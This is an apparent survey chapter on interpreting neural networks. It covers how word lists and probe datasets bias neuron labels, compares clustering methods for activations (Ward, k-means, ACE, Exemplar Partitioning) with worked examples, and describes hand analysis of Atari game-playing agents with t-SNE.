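*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a probe dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet".

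| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If "pet" is missing from the list, "dog" has the best IoU, but it is too narrow. The first column gives "animal", which is too broad. The unit hasn't changed, and a reader who sees only the winning word can't tell that the list lacked a better one.

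The table also affects how much to trust some of the evidence for labelling methods. People who judge a description by looking only at a unit's top images are measuring the first column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". Bau and colleagues had people check Network Dissection's labels this way. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions, first by randomly removing half of a concept's labels and then, in a separate test, by adding labels that did not belong. A reliable score should fall in both tests, but only five did: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The two scores they list for Kopf and colleagues' test with generated pictures are not among the five. Kopf and colleagues showed that those scores can still separate a right description from an unrelated one, but the scores may not detect a description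 that is too broad or too narrow.

Some evidence suggests that gaps in the list matter in practice. In the crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues first compared methods automatically, using the correlation between a neuron's activations and SigLIP's estimate of whether the description fits each image. On a late layer of ResNet-50, Network Dissection, which takes its concepts from Broden, scored 0.12, and CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from a word list, scored 0.19. The researchers think the likely reason is that Broden lacks animal species, since many of the ImageNet categories the network had learned are species. They say methods based on Broden might do better on networks trained on scenes. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the list, though, because the two methods also differ in how they match concepts to neurons.

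Letting a language model write descriptions freely might remove the problem. *LINE* (2026) introduces such a method, which combines a language model with an image generator and needs no word list. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) show a vision-language model both images that activate a neuron and similar images that do not, then have it propose labels. They report that these labels are more faithful and more specific than those from existing methods. Contrasting images should especially help with the "animal" problem, because a picture of a bear that does not activate the unit is evidence against the broader word.

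In the crowd study, however, a method that used a fixed list of concepts beat free descriptions, at least for the two networks studied. Oikarinen and colleagues had people rate the descriptions that five methods gave for 200 neurons. The best method, Linear Explanations, chose a single concept from the list and had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods in which language models write the descriptions scored about 0.12. The researchers suspect that these two methods focus too much on the images that activate a neuron most and describe them too specifically, whereas Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations. SigLIP helped produce the winning descriptions and also supplied part of the evidence in the ratings, but Linear Explanations still came first when the researchers left SigLIP's estimates out of the ratings.

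Statistical guarantees do not fill the gaps in a list. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far the chosen concept can fall short of the best one available. Suppose that every concept's measured score is within r of its true score. The winner's score may be too high by r and the best concept's score too low by r, so the winner is at most 2r worse than the best. If the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ this holds for

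r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of randomly drawn probe images and |C| is the number of concepts on the list. With 10,000 images, δ = 0.05 and Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts, r is 0.023. With a list of 20,000 English words, it is 0.026. So lengthening the list costs very little certainty. But "best" here means the best concept on the list. Yan and colleagues also have a method that gives each neuron a set of likely concepts, and its guarantee explicitly assumes that the right concept is on the list and scores higher than the others by some margin.

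Some scores may not show when every available label fits poorly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests labels by generating pictures of each concept and measuring a neuron's average response to them. It then rescales the responses so that the strongest on the list becomes 1 and the weakest 0. The best available label therefore always gets a perfect score, however poorly it describes the neuron.

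### The same neuron under two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same method to interpret the same network twice, changing only the labelled images. The network was a ResNet18 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used 19,733 images from ADE20K the first time and 10,103 from Pascal the second, both parts of Broden.

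They labelled 123 neurons with Network Dissection under each dataset, and 60 of them got very different labels. These are some of their examples, with the IoU in brackets:

| Neuron | Label with ADE20K | Label with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
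| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The first two rows are harmless, but a pool table and a horse have no obvious connection. Neuron 239 might respond to both, with each dataset revealing only one of the two responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this and found that the concept from the other dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off, which is evidence against that explanation for most of the neurons.

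Network Dissection's threshold probably contributes to the bias. If a dataset contains few pool tables, the top 0.5% of a pool-table unit's activations will still contain something, and the method will label the unit with that instead.

Part of the change may be ordinary instability. Yan and colleagues resampled a probe dataset 100 times, drawing images at random with replacement, and relabelled every neuron each time. The table shows how often, on average, a neuron's most common label came up in three image classifiers.

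| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |

Network Dissection gave a different label in about a fifth of the runs on ResNet-50, even though the images came from the same source. When Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the dataset, almost half of their neurons got very different labels. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Yan and colleagues counted even small changes of label and used different networks. But changing the dataset seems to alter the labels considerably more than resampling it does. The ConvNeXt figure is worrying in its own right, because a single run of Network Dissection on that network is a poor guide to what a repeat would give.

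Concept vectors also depend heavily on the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", on each of two datasets and compared the two directions for each concept. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.078, an angle of about 85 degrees. For "rock" it was slightly negative. Yet the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, with an average score above 85%, where guessing would score 50%.

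Both directions for "rock" may be usable for finding rocks, because a layer with hundreds of units has many directions that separate the same two sets of pictures. But the choice of direction can change the result when TCAV tests whether a concept affects the network's answers. In the earlier example, the zebra score changed at the rates ∇h = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), and the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) for "striped" gave S = 0.46. If another set of striped pictures had produced the perpendicular direction (0, 1, 0), S would have been −0.2, and stripes would have appeared to count against "zebra". Some of the difference between the two "rock" directions could also come from fitting them to a limited number of examples. Comparing vectors fitted to two halves of ADE20K would show how much.

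Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried a simple method that explains each scene category as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. For a hockey arena, the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. The researchers suspect that much of the difference arises because some concepts are more common in one dataset than in the other. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, and "dog" was among the top Pascal concepts for a corn field.

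### Choosing the concepts that one expects

The people who choose the labels naturally include what they would look for themselves. Cordts and colleagues selected classes for Cityscapes by how common they were, their relevance to the application, the effort needed to annotate them and their compatibility with existing datasets. They left 11 rare classes out of the benchmark. These choices are sensible for training a car to recognise a street, but a network may rely on something rare or irrelevant to that application, and an interpretability researcher who borrows the labels would have no way to find it.

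Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. An analysis attributes its answers to a neuron thought to detect lung opacity, but the neuron actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. A doctor listing concepts would surely include lung opacity and would probably never think of the markings. If the markings and lung opacity tend to appear together, the neuron will match lung opacity, which will seem to confirm the wrong label.

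It is hard to measure how often this happens. Ramaswamy and colleagues offer indirect evidence by testing whether the concepts in an explanation are easier to learn than the category they explain. A network that recognises bathrooms by their toilets should presumably be better at recognising toilets than bathrooms. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect labelled concepts from the activations of a ResNet18 and compared the results with how well a scene network recognises its categories. They used average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable, and took higher values to mean that a concept or category is easier to learn.

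"Bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five most important concepts in its explanation were toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Across Broden, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene categories. For a dataset of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

This comparison is biased against the concepts, because an entire network was trained to recognise the scene categories, while each concept got only a linear classifier on activations shaped by training for something else. A low score for screen doors may therefore partly reflect that nobody trained a network to detect them. Even so, it is hard to believe that a network identifies bathrooms by their screen doors if a classifier can hardly detect screen doors in the network's activations. Explaining bathrooms by their fittings sounds right to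 people, but there may be little else to support the explanation.

A longer list of concepts would leave fewer gaps, but people have trouble using one. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk. Three groups saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the group. They ticked the concepts they could see and guessed which of four scene categories the network had chosen. A fourth group saw example photographs from each category instead of concepts.

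| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

With 32 concepts, people missed over 40% of those that were present, much as ADE20K's outside annotators left many objects unlabelled. The concepts barely helped them predict the network's answer. The gap between 64.8% and 60.0% is small compared with the standard deviations, which were between 22 and 31 percentage points. Asked how many concepts an explanation should have, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might well accept a longer list. The length of the list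 matters less for Network Dissection, which gives each unit only one label.

### Matching the probe data to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This should help because a network trained to recognise scenes has had many chances to learn about pool tables, and ADE20K, which covers about 900 kinds of scene, is a more natural place to look for them than Pascal. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly suggest that Broden suits scene networks better than ImageNet networks.

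The advice requires labeled images like the training images, and few such datasets exist. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this pushes researchers toward Broden and one dataset of birds, whatever network they are studying. If labeling takes anything like Cityscapes' 1.5 hours per image, most research groups cannot make a new dataset for each network. A closely matched dataset can also preserve the problem it is meant to solve. If pneumonia patients in the training data mostly came from the hospital with the markings, a matching probe dataset will have the same pattern, and lung opacity will still look like the right label. To tell whether the feature responds to the opacity or the markings, researchers would need X-rays that show one without the other.

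Clustering would also depend on the choice of inputs. Photographs without horses cannot produce a horse cluster, and the proportions matter too, because k-means reduces the total squared distance and so tends to place more centroids where there are more activations. Suppose an analyst divides each of Ramaswamy and colleagues' two datasets into 50 clusters, using one activation per photograph. The clusters would average 202 photographs for Pascal and 395 for ADE20K. Pascal has about 1,200 photographs with dogs, which could fill six clusters, perhaps split by setting or pose. ADE20K has only about 100, which would probably end up in a cluster of living rooms or gardens, and the analyst might conclude that the network does not distinguish dogs. This follows from how k-means works, but measuring the size of the effect in a real network would take an experiment.

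However, clustering makes the recommended remedy much cheaper. It needs no labels to form the clusters, so the analyst can run it on the network's own training images, or on new images from the same source, without paying anyone to annotate them. Inconsistent annotators and gaps in a list of concepts cannot affect which activations are grouped together. If the hospital's markings affect the activations enough, the X-rays that carry them may form a cluster even though nobody thought to look for markings. Somebody would still have to look at that cluster and notice what the X-rays have in common, and a doctor who expects lung opacity could make the same mistake there.

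## How to cluster the activations of a trained network

To cluster a network's activations, an analyst picks inputs and a layer, runs the inputs through the network, saves the activations and perhaps rescales them. The analyst then chooses a distance measure, an algorithm and the number or size of the clusters. None of these steps requires labeled inputs, but every choice affects the resulting clusters.

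Three methods differ in these choices. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) clusters words in BERT, an early and widely used language model. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) clusters pieces of photographs with a method called ACE. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) groups a language model's activations as they arrive, without storing them all.

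| | BERT recipe | ACE | Exemplar Partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About 210,000 words in news sentences | About 7,250 pieces of 50 photographs | Text, until new groups stop appearing |
| Layer | Each layer separately | One late layer | One layer at a time |
| Distance | Euclidean | Euclidean | Cosine, after centring |
| Algorithm | Ward's hierarchical clustering | K-means | Leader clustering |
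| Number of clusters | 1,000 | 25, some of them then dropped | Depends on a distance threshold |

### Choosing the inputs and the layer

Dalvi and colleagues began with a news collection of 359 million tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks). They drew 250,000 sentences at random, which gave about 5 million tokens, and kept about 210,000 of these after dropping words that occurred once, words that occurred more than ten times, and grammatical words such as "the" and "of". A word that occurs in five sentences has five activations, which can end up in different clusters. When BERT split a word into pieces, the researchers averaged the activations of the pieces.

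They made these cuts to save memory, but discarding 96% of the tokens probably affects the clusters. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, measured the effect of a milder filter on layer 20 of the language model Llama-2-7B. They removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data, and compared the clusters with part-of-speech tags such as "plural noun". A cluster matched a tag if at least 95% of its words had that tag. The share of clusters that matched a tag fell from 27.5% to 22.2%, and the share of tags with at least one matching cluster fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. Part of the second drop is probably due to tags that cover only a few very common words, such as "to", which the filter removes.

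With photographs, the analyst also has to decide how much of the picture counts as one input. A photograph of a police van shows wheels, a logo and asphalt, but k-means can put it in only one cluster. ACE avoids this by cutting each photograph into segments. Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 training photographs from one ImageNet category and divided each into 15, then 50, then 80 segments using SLIC, a program that groups neighbouring pixels that look alike. The larger segments can contain whole objects, and the smaller ones patches of colour or texture. The researchers enlarged each segment to the size of a normal photograph, filled the rest with grey and ran it through the network by itself. A wheel surrounded by grey looks little like anything in the training data, so its activation may differ from the one the same wheel produces as part of a van.

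The choice of layer affects which similarities the clusters reflect. Dalvi and colleagues compared the clusters in each layer of BERT with existing word lists and tags. Clusters of words that share a string of letters were most common in the embedding layer, before BERT uses the rest of the sentence. Clusters that matched parts of speech were mostly in the middle and higher layers, and clusters of words that come first in their sentence appeared only near the end of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of the image classifier Inception-V3. Earlier layers were better at grouping colours and textures and later ones at grouping objects, so they chose a late layer, "mixed_8", as a compromise. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool built on ACE, uses "mixed4c" by default and lets the user change the layer.

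### Centring, scaling and distance

Activations often have a large part in common, which can hide the differences between them. Suppose a layer with two units gives (10, 1) for one input and (10, −1) for another. The cosine similarity of these activations is 99/101 = 0.98, so they look almost identical. After subtracting (10, 0) from both, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1. Rumbelow centres the activations for this reason, and then scales each one to length 1:

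φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

To find the centre μ, Rumbelow scales each activation in a sample to length 1, averages them, and scales the average to length 1. This gives the direction the activations have in common. Multiplying it by the average extent of the original activations along that direction gives μ, which is (10, 0) in the example.

Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, depends only on the angle between two activations. This makes sense if a concept corresponds to a direction, but it ignores length. An activation that barely differs from the centre counts as much as one far away in the same direction, even if the small difference is noise. Dalvi and colleagues and Ghorbani and colleagues used Euclidean distance instead. Centring doesn't change this distance, because subtracting μ from both activations leaves their difference the same. Scaling the activations to length 1 does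 change it, making the squared Euclidean distance exactly twice the cosine distance, so both distances then give every activation the same nearest neighbours.

*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) makes two other adjustments for image networks. It removes information about where in the picture a unit was active, since otherwise a lamp on the left could end up far from the same lamp on the right. It also rescales each unit separately, so that a unit with values from 0 to 100 doesn't influence the clusters far more than one with values from 0 to 1. However, this rescaling gives up an advantage of clustering, because rotating the activation space can then change the clusters.

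### Ward's method and its memory cost

Hierarchical clustering, which Elman used for his tree of nouns and verbs, starts with every activation in a cluster of its own and keeps merging two clusters until only one is left. Dalvi and colleagues chose the merges by Ward's criterion, which picks the pair whose merger adds least to J, the sum of squared distances that k-means also tries to reduce. Merging clusters of n₁ and n₂ activations with centroids μ₁ and μ₂ adds

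n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

We reuse the six points from the earlier k-means example: A (0, 0), B (3, 0), C (0, 3), D (8, 8), E (8, 11) and F (11, 8).

1. Merging A with B adds ½ × 9 = 4.5, and no other merge costs less. (Three others cost the same, and the algorithm needs some rule for ties.)
2. Merging D with E also adds 4.5.
3. Adding C to A and B costs ⅔ × 11.25 = 7.5.
4. Adding F to D and E also costs 7.5. The total is now 24, the same as k-means reached with two clusters.
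5. Merging the last two clusters adds 1.5 × 128 = 192.

To get K clusters, the analyst stops when K are left. The jump from 7.5 to 192 makes two the obvious choice here. The "elbow" method formalises this by plotting J against K and finding the point after which adding clusters changes J little. The silhouette method compares an activation's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b. The activation's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the best K has the highest average score. For point A, a is 3 and b is 12.8, so the score is 0.77.

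Dalvi and colleagues tried both methods on BERT and did not get reliable results. They set K to 1,000 based on cluster sizes, to avoid many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. Language may have no single right K. For example, one branch of their tree contained decimal numbers and split into percentages and amounts of money. The whole branch and its two halves are all reasonable groups, and K determines which of them the analyst gets.

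Memory is the main limit on Ward's method. The usual procedure needs the distance between every pair of activations, and 200,000 activations form about 20 billion pairs. At 8 bytes each, the distances alone take 160 GB, and Dalvi and colleagues put the actual requirement at about 400 GB. The requirement grows with the square of the number of activations, so 25 million activations, 125 times as many, would need 125² × 400 GB, or about 6 million GB. The activations themselves would fit in about 77 GB, at 768 numbers each and 4 bytes per number.

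The tree also provides no built-in way to assign a new word to a cluster. Dalvi and colleagues tried choosing the cluster with the nearest centroid, but this was inaccurate because many clusters had irregular shapes, so they had to train a classifier instead.

### Replacing Ward's method with k-means

K-means compares each activation with K centroids instead of with every other activation, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of activations. Hawasly and colleagues tested whether K-means finds equally good clusters. They trained BERT to tag parts of speech, clustered the activations of its last layer into 600 groups and counted matches with the tags, as before. They also tested the leaders algorithm, which makes one pass through the data and merges activations within a set distance of an earlier one. They then applied Ward's method to the merged groups.

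| Method | Activations | Clusters that match a tag | Tags matched | Memory | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | – | – |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 13.6 GB | 9.0 hours |

The memory and time figures are averages over the last three layers. K-means did at least as well on the same data and handled nearly four times as much data with about 3% of the memory. The benefit of using more data was at least as large as the difference between the algorithms. In the leaders test, the researchers searched for a threshold that would shrink the data enough to fit into 500 GB, so the hardware limited the resolution.

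However, the comparison used networks trained to separate the same categories the researchers then looked for. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, caution that k-means may produce less coherent concepts than hierarchical clustering. They had language models rank the concepts, with mixed results. For movie reviews, hierarchical clustering ranked above k-means in RoBERTa, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, but for news articles k-means ranked far higher in Llama-2.

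They also measured memory use on movie reviews, using Qwen2.5 activations of 2,048 numbers each. Hierarchical clustering took 229 GB for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets. K-means took 17.5 GB for 500,000. Their own method trains a small network to rebuild each activation from the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of learned vectors. They choose the number of vectors in advance. The method took 2.5 GB and about 9 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for k-means. Because it trains on small batches, its memory use hardly grows with the amount of data.

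K-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size, a weakness that may matter more for interpretation. For example, 1,000 activations might be spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, with a separate group of 10 activations at 13. With two clusters, keeping the groups apart gives a J of about 8,330. Cutting the large group in half and adding the small group to the nearer half gives about 2,380. Because k-means minimizes J, it tends to split the large group and hide the small one. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found this tendency when clustering stretches of speech into words. A few words are very common and most are rare. In all three languages tested, methods that build clusters from the bottom up recovered the vocabulary better than k-means did. Concepts in a text probably vary in frequency similarly.

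Ward's method only partly solves the problem, since it adds up the same squared distances and would give the same wrong result in this example. Hawasly and colleagues found that it produced more small clusters and more very large ones than k-means. Its median cluster had 275 words, compared with 319 for k-means.

### ACE: k-means on pieces of photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet categories, one at a time. After collecting the activations of a category's segments, they followed these steps:

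1. Run k-means with K = 25. The average cluster has about 290 segments.
2. In each cluster, keep the 40 segments closest to the centroid and discard the rest.
3. Drop clusters that are not typical of the category. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half of the 50 photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. (These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments.)
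4. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the examples of the concept.

In the last step, clustering replaces the person who used to collect pictures of stripes, so the only labels ACE needs are the categories in the network's training data. But ACE keeps at most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments, and its frequency rule deliberately excludes anything found in only a few photographs, such as the grass in a single picture of a van. If a hospital's markings appeared on 3 out of 50 X-rays, the rule would probably exclude them too.

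The trimmed clusters are coherent. About 30 people looked at sets of six images and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for concepts from Broden. But the test covers only the 40 segments nearest to each centroid, which should look more alike than the other 250. People agreed less about what the clusters were. When they described a cluster in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym.

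For "basketball", the most important cluster contained the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers checked 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48. Clustering can find concepts like this one, which a person listing concepts for basketball might well have forgotten. Other clusters seemed to be duplicates. ACE found three kinds of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny), and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treats them differently or whether they should have been one cluster.

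The researchers chose k-means after trying other algorithms. One, affinity propagation, sets the number of clusters itself, but it typically produced 30 to 70, which they then had to merge. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, describes some later versions of ACE that add further criteria to the clustering or first mask the parts of a picture that contributed little to the network's answer.

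### Exemplar Partitioning: clustering a stream

Ward's method and standard k-means both need all the activations before they start. Leader clustering reads them once, in order, and keeps only one representative for each group, which Rumbelow calls an exemplar. Exemplar Partitioning works like this:

1. Take a sample of activations, calculate the centre μ, and measure the cosine distances between pairs of centred activations within each batch.
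2. Choose a percentile p. The threshold θ is the distance that p% of the pairs fall below, averaged over the batches. With p = 2, about 2% of pairs are closer together than θ.
3. Read a new batch and compare each activation with the existing exemplars. If the nearest one is within θ, the activation joins its region.
4. Go through the remaining activations in order. The first becomes a new exemplar, and each later one either joins a new exemplar within θ or becomes one itself.
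5. Stop when a whole batch produces no new exemplar. A batch has 128 pieces of text with 128 tokens each, or 16,384 activations.

An exemplar stays fixed once chosen. It is more usual to represent each group by the running mean of its members, but Rumbelow gives two reasons against this. The mean may be a point that the network never produces, while an exemplar is a real activation from a known piece of text. A running mean also moves as its group grows, which changes which activations join later. In Rumbelow's trials, this often led to huge groups that drifted towards the overall mean and included most of the data.

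For layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the percentile had a large effect on the result:

| Percentile p | Regions | Activations read before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,064 |
| 8 | 325 | 475,136 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1,015,808 |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5,029,888 |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15,089,664 |

The largest of these sets, with 20,295 exemplars of 2,304 numbers each, takes only about 190 MB at 4 bytes per number. Rumbelow acknowledges that a batch with no new exemplar does not prove that there is nothing left to find, and did not tune the length of the wait. At p = 10, if the activations were independent of one another, a kind that makes up one in a million activations would have a 71% chance of never appearing before the algorithm stopped.

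### How the order of the data changes the regions

Leader clustering can give different results when the same activations arrive in a different order. Take three activations that point at 0, 25 and 50 degrees, and a threshold of 30 degrees. If 0 comes first, it becomes an exemplar. The activation at 25 is close enough to join it, but the one at 50 is not. It becomes a second exemplar, so there are two regions. If 25 comes first, the other two are both within 30 degrees and join it, so there is only one region. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with 25 give one region and the other four give two.

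Rumbelow cannot remove this effect but tries to predict which regions it will disturb. The prediction uses the number of activations in a region, |C|, and the region's coherence, c, which is the length of the average of its members after centring and scaling. If all the members point the same way, c is 1, and it gets smaller as they spread out. For a region that contains all three activations in the example, c is 0.94. The statistic is

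D = log₁₀(|C| c²)

A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has D = log₁₀(250) = 2.4. One with five members and a coherence of 0.98 has D = 0.7. The larger region should be more stable, because the mean of many activations is more reliable even when they are fairly spread out.

To test this, Rumbelow put the same text in five different orders and ran the algorithm on each, at p = 2, 4 and 8. Rumbelow then paired the regions of every two runs by the cosine similarity of their means. A region's stability is its average similarity to its partners in the other four runs. Spearman's rank correlation between D and stability, which would be 1 if both ranked the regions identically, was 0.68, 0.69 and 0.67. Average stability was 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest D and 0.59 to 0.62 for the fifth with the lowest.

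So D is useful for ranking regions, although most of its predictive power comes from size. The logarithm of the member count alone gave correlations of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.62, so coherence adds little. Even the most stable fifth of regions differ substantially across runs, since a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The averages also leave out regions that had no match in any other run, which may make the algorithm look a little more stable than it is.

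Rumbelow suggests setting aside regions with a low D before interpreting the rest. Because D depends heavily on size, this would mostly remove small regions, including any that contain a rare but real concept. An analyst looking for something unusual could instead rerun the algorithm in several orders and check whether the small region reappears.

The other algorithms can also be unstable. The result of k-means depends on its starting centroids, so Hawasly and colleagues ran it ten times from different starting centroids. Ward's method always gives the same tree for the same data, except when there are ties, but Dalvi and colleagues clustered only a small random sample of the news, and another sample could have given a different tree.

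### Deciding how many clusters to make

Researchers using similar methods often choose different settings. Hawasly and colleagues used 600 clusters because the earlier work on BERT had found 600 to 1,000 satisfactory. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used 400 and also changed the filter, dropping words that occurred fewer than five times and keeping up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word. ConceptExplainer makes 10 clusters per category, whereas ACE made 25.

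Researchers sometimes choose the number of clusters by looking at the results. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) clustered photographs that were difficult for a hair-colour classifier. The researchers started with two clusters, looked through 50 images from each and settled on three. One of the three contained many blond men, along with some blonde women who had short or tied-back hair or larger chins. The researchers saw a pattern in that cluster and marked it for retraining. They formed the clusters without labelling any photographs, but their judgement of what made a good group helped decide how many clusters to use.

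Labels can also influence the number of clusters indirectly. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) uses k-means to divide a single unit's activations into ranges, then describes each range with concepts from ADE20K. It uses five ranges because a larger number mostly repeated the same descriptions and lowered the average score. The clustering used no labels, but comparing different numbers of ranges this way required ADE20K's labels.

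Some methods set a distance threshold instead of the number of clusters. Exemplar Partitioning does this, and *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) does it with hierarchical clustering. The number of clusters then depends on both the threshold and the data. With the same threshold at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow got 73 regions for chat, 62 for mathematics and 42 for computer code. The threshold must still be chosen, and that choice can change what the clusters mean.

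Rumbelow demonstrated this with 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each containing a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. A coarse threshold (p = 33.5) gave three regions, one for each final colour. A finer one (p = 21.5) gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. At p = 10 there were 29, which matched the pairs much less well. Rumbelow had written the prompts and so could recognise both the three regions and the six as correct. With ordinary text, nobody knows the correct groups in advance, so the analyst has to read the clusters to judge whether the threshold was good.

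## A worked case in game-playing agents, by hand and by clustering

Networks that play video games are useful for comparing manual interpretation with clustering, because researchers have tried both on them and anyone can watch a recording to see whether a description fits. These networks control agents, programs that learn to play through reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives the state of the game, usually the last few frames on the screen, and chooses an action. Sometimes it gets a reward, such as points, and training adjusts the network to collect more reward over time.

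Game frames come without labels describing what they show. An image classifier has output units for categories such as "lamp" and "horse", but a game-playing network outputs actions or estimates of future reward. Researchers have to find out for themselves whether its activations distinguish, for example, a full oxygen tank from an empty one.

### Interpreting three Atari games by hand

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate how much reward the agent can expect after each possible action. The agents played three Atari games: Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. The manual procedure had five steps:

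1. Train a DQN.
2. Let it play. For every state, save the activation of the last hidden layer, the frame and the gradients, which show how much each pixel affects the network's estimate.
3. Use t-SNE to turn the activations into points on a map.
4. Display the map.
5. Analyse the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, by hand.

The researchers recorded 120,000 states, each with an activation of 512 numbers. They first used principal component analysis to keep only the 50 directions in which the activations varied most, which made the data small enough for the third step.

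t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, arranges points in two or three dimensions so that inputs with similar activations end up near each other. It turns the distance between every two activations into a similarity p, which falls quickly as the distance grows, and scales these so that they add up to 1. It then places the points on the map at random, calculates a similarity q for each pair from their distance on the map, and moves the points step by step to reduce

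C = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose two states have similar activations, with p = 0.1, but are far apart on the map, with q = 0.01. With natural logarithms, they add 0.23 to C. Two states with dissimilar activations that are close together on the map, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, change C by only −0.02. They also raise C indirectly, because a high q for one pair leaves less for the others, but t-SNE still penalizes separating neighbours much more than it penalizes placing unrelated points together. The width of a gap between two groups is therefore a poor guide to how different their activations are. A new random start can also produce a different map, and t-SNE has no formula for placing a new state on an existing map.

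The map shows clumps of points without any indication of what they have in common. Zahavy and colleagues coloured the points by properties that every game has, such as the network's reward estimate, the time and the chosen action. They also wrote code to extract properties specific to each game from the frames:

| Game | Properties coded for the game |
|---|---|
| Breakout | Positions of paddle and ball, direction of the ball, missing bricks, whether there is a tunnel through the bricks |
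| Seaquest | Position and direction of the submarine, oxygen, enemies, divers to collect, divers on board, lives |
| Pacman | Position and direction of the player, bricks left, distance to the nearest ghost, lives, whether the ghosts are vulnerable, whether a bonus box is visible |

Clicking on a point displayed its frame and a saliency map, and two buttons moved to the next or previous state. The researchers used all this to decide the boundaries between clusters and what each one represented. They called the hand-coded features "very powerful" but said their drawback was the manual work they required.

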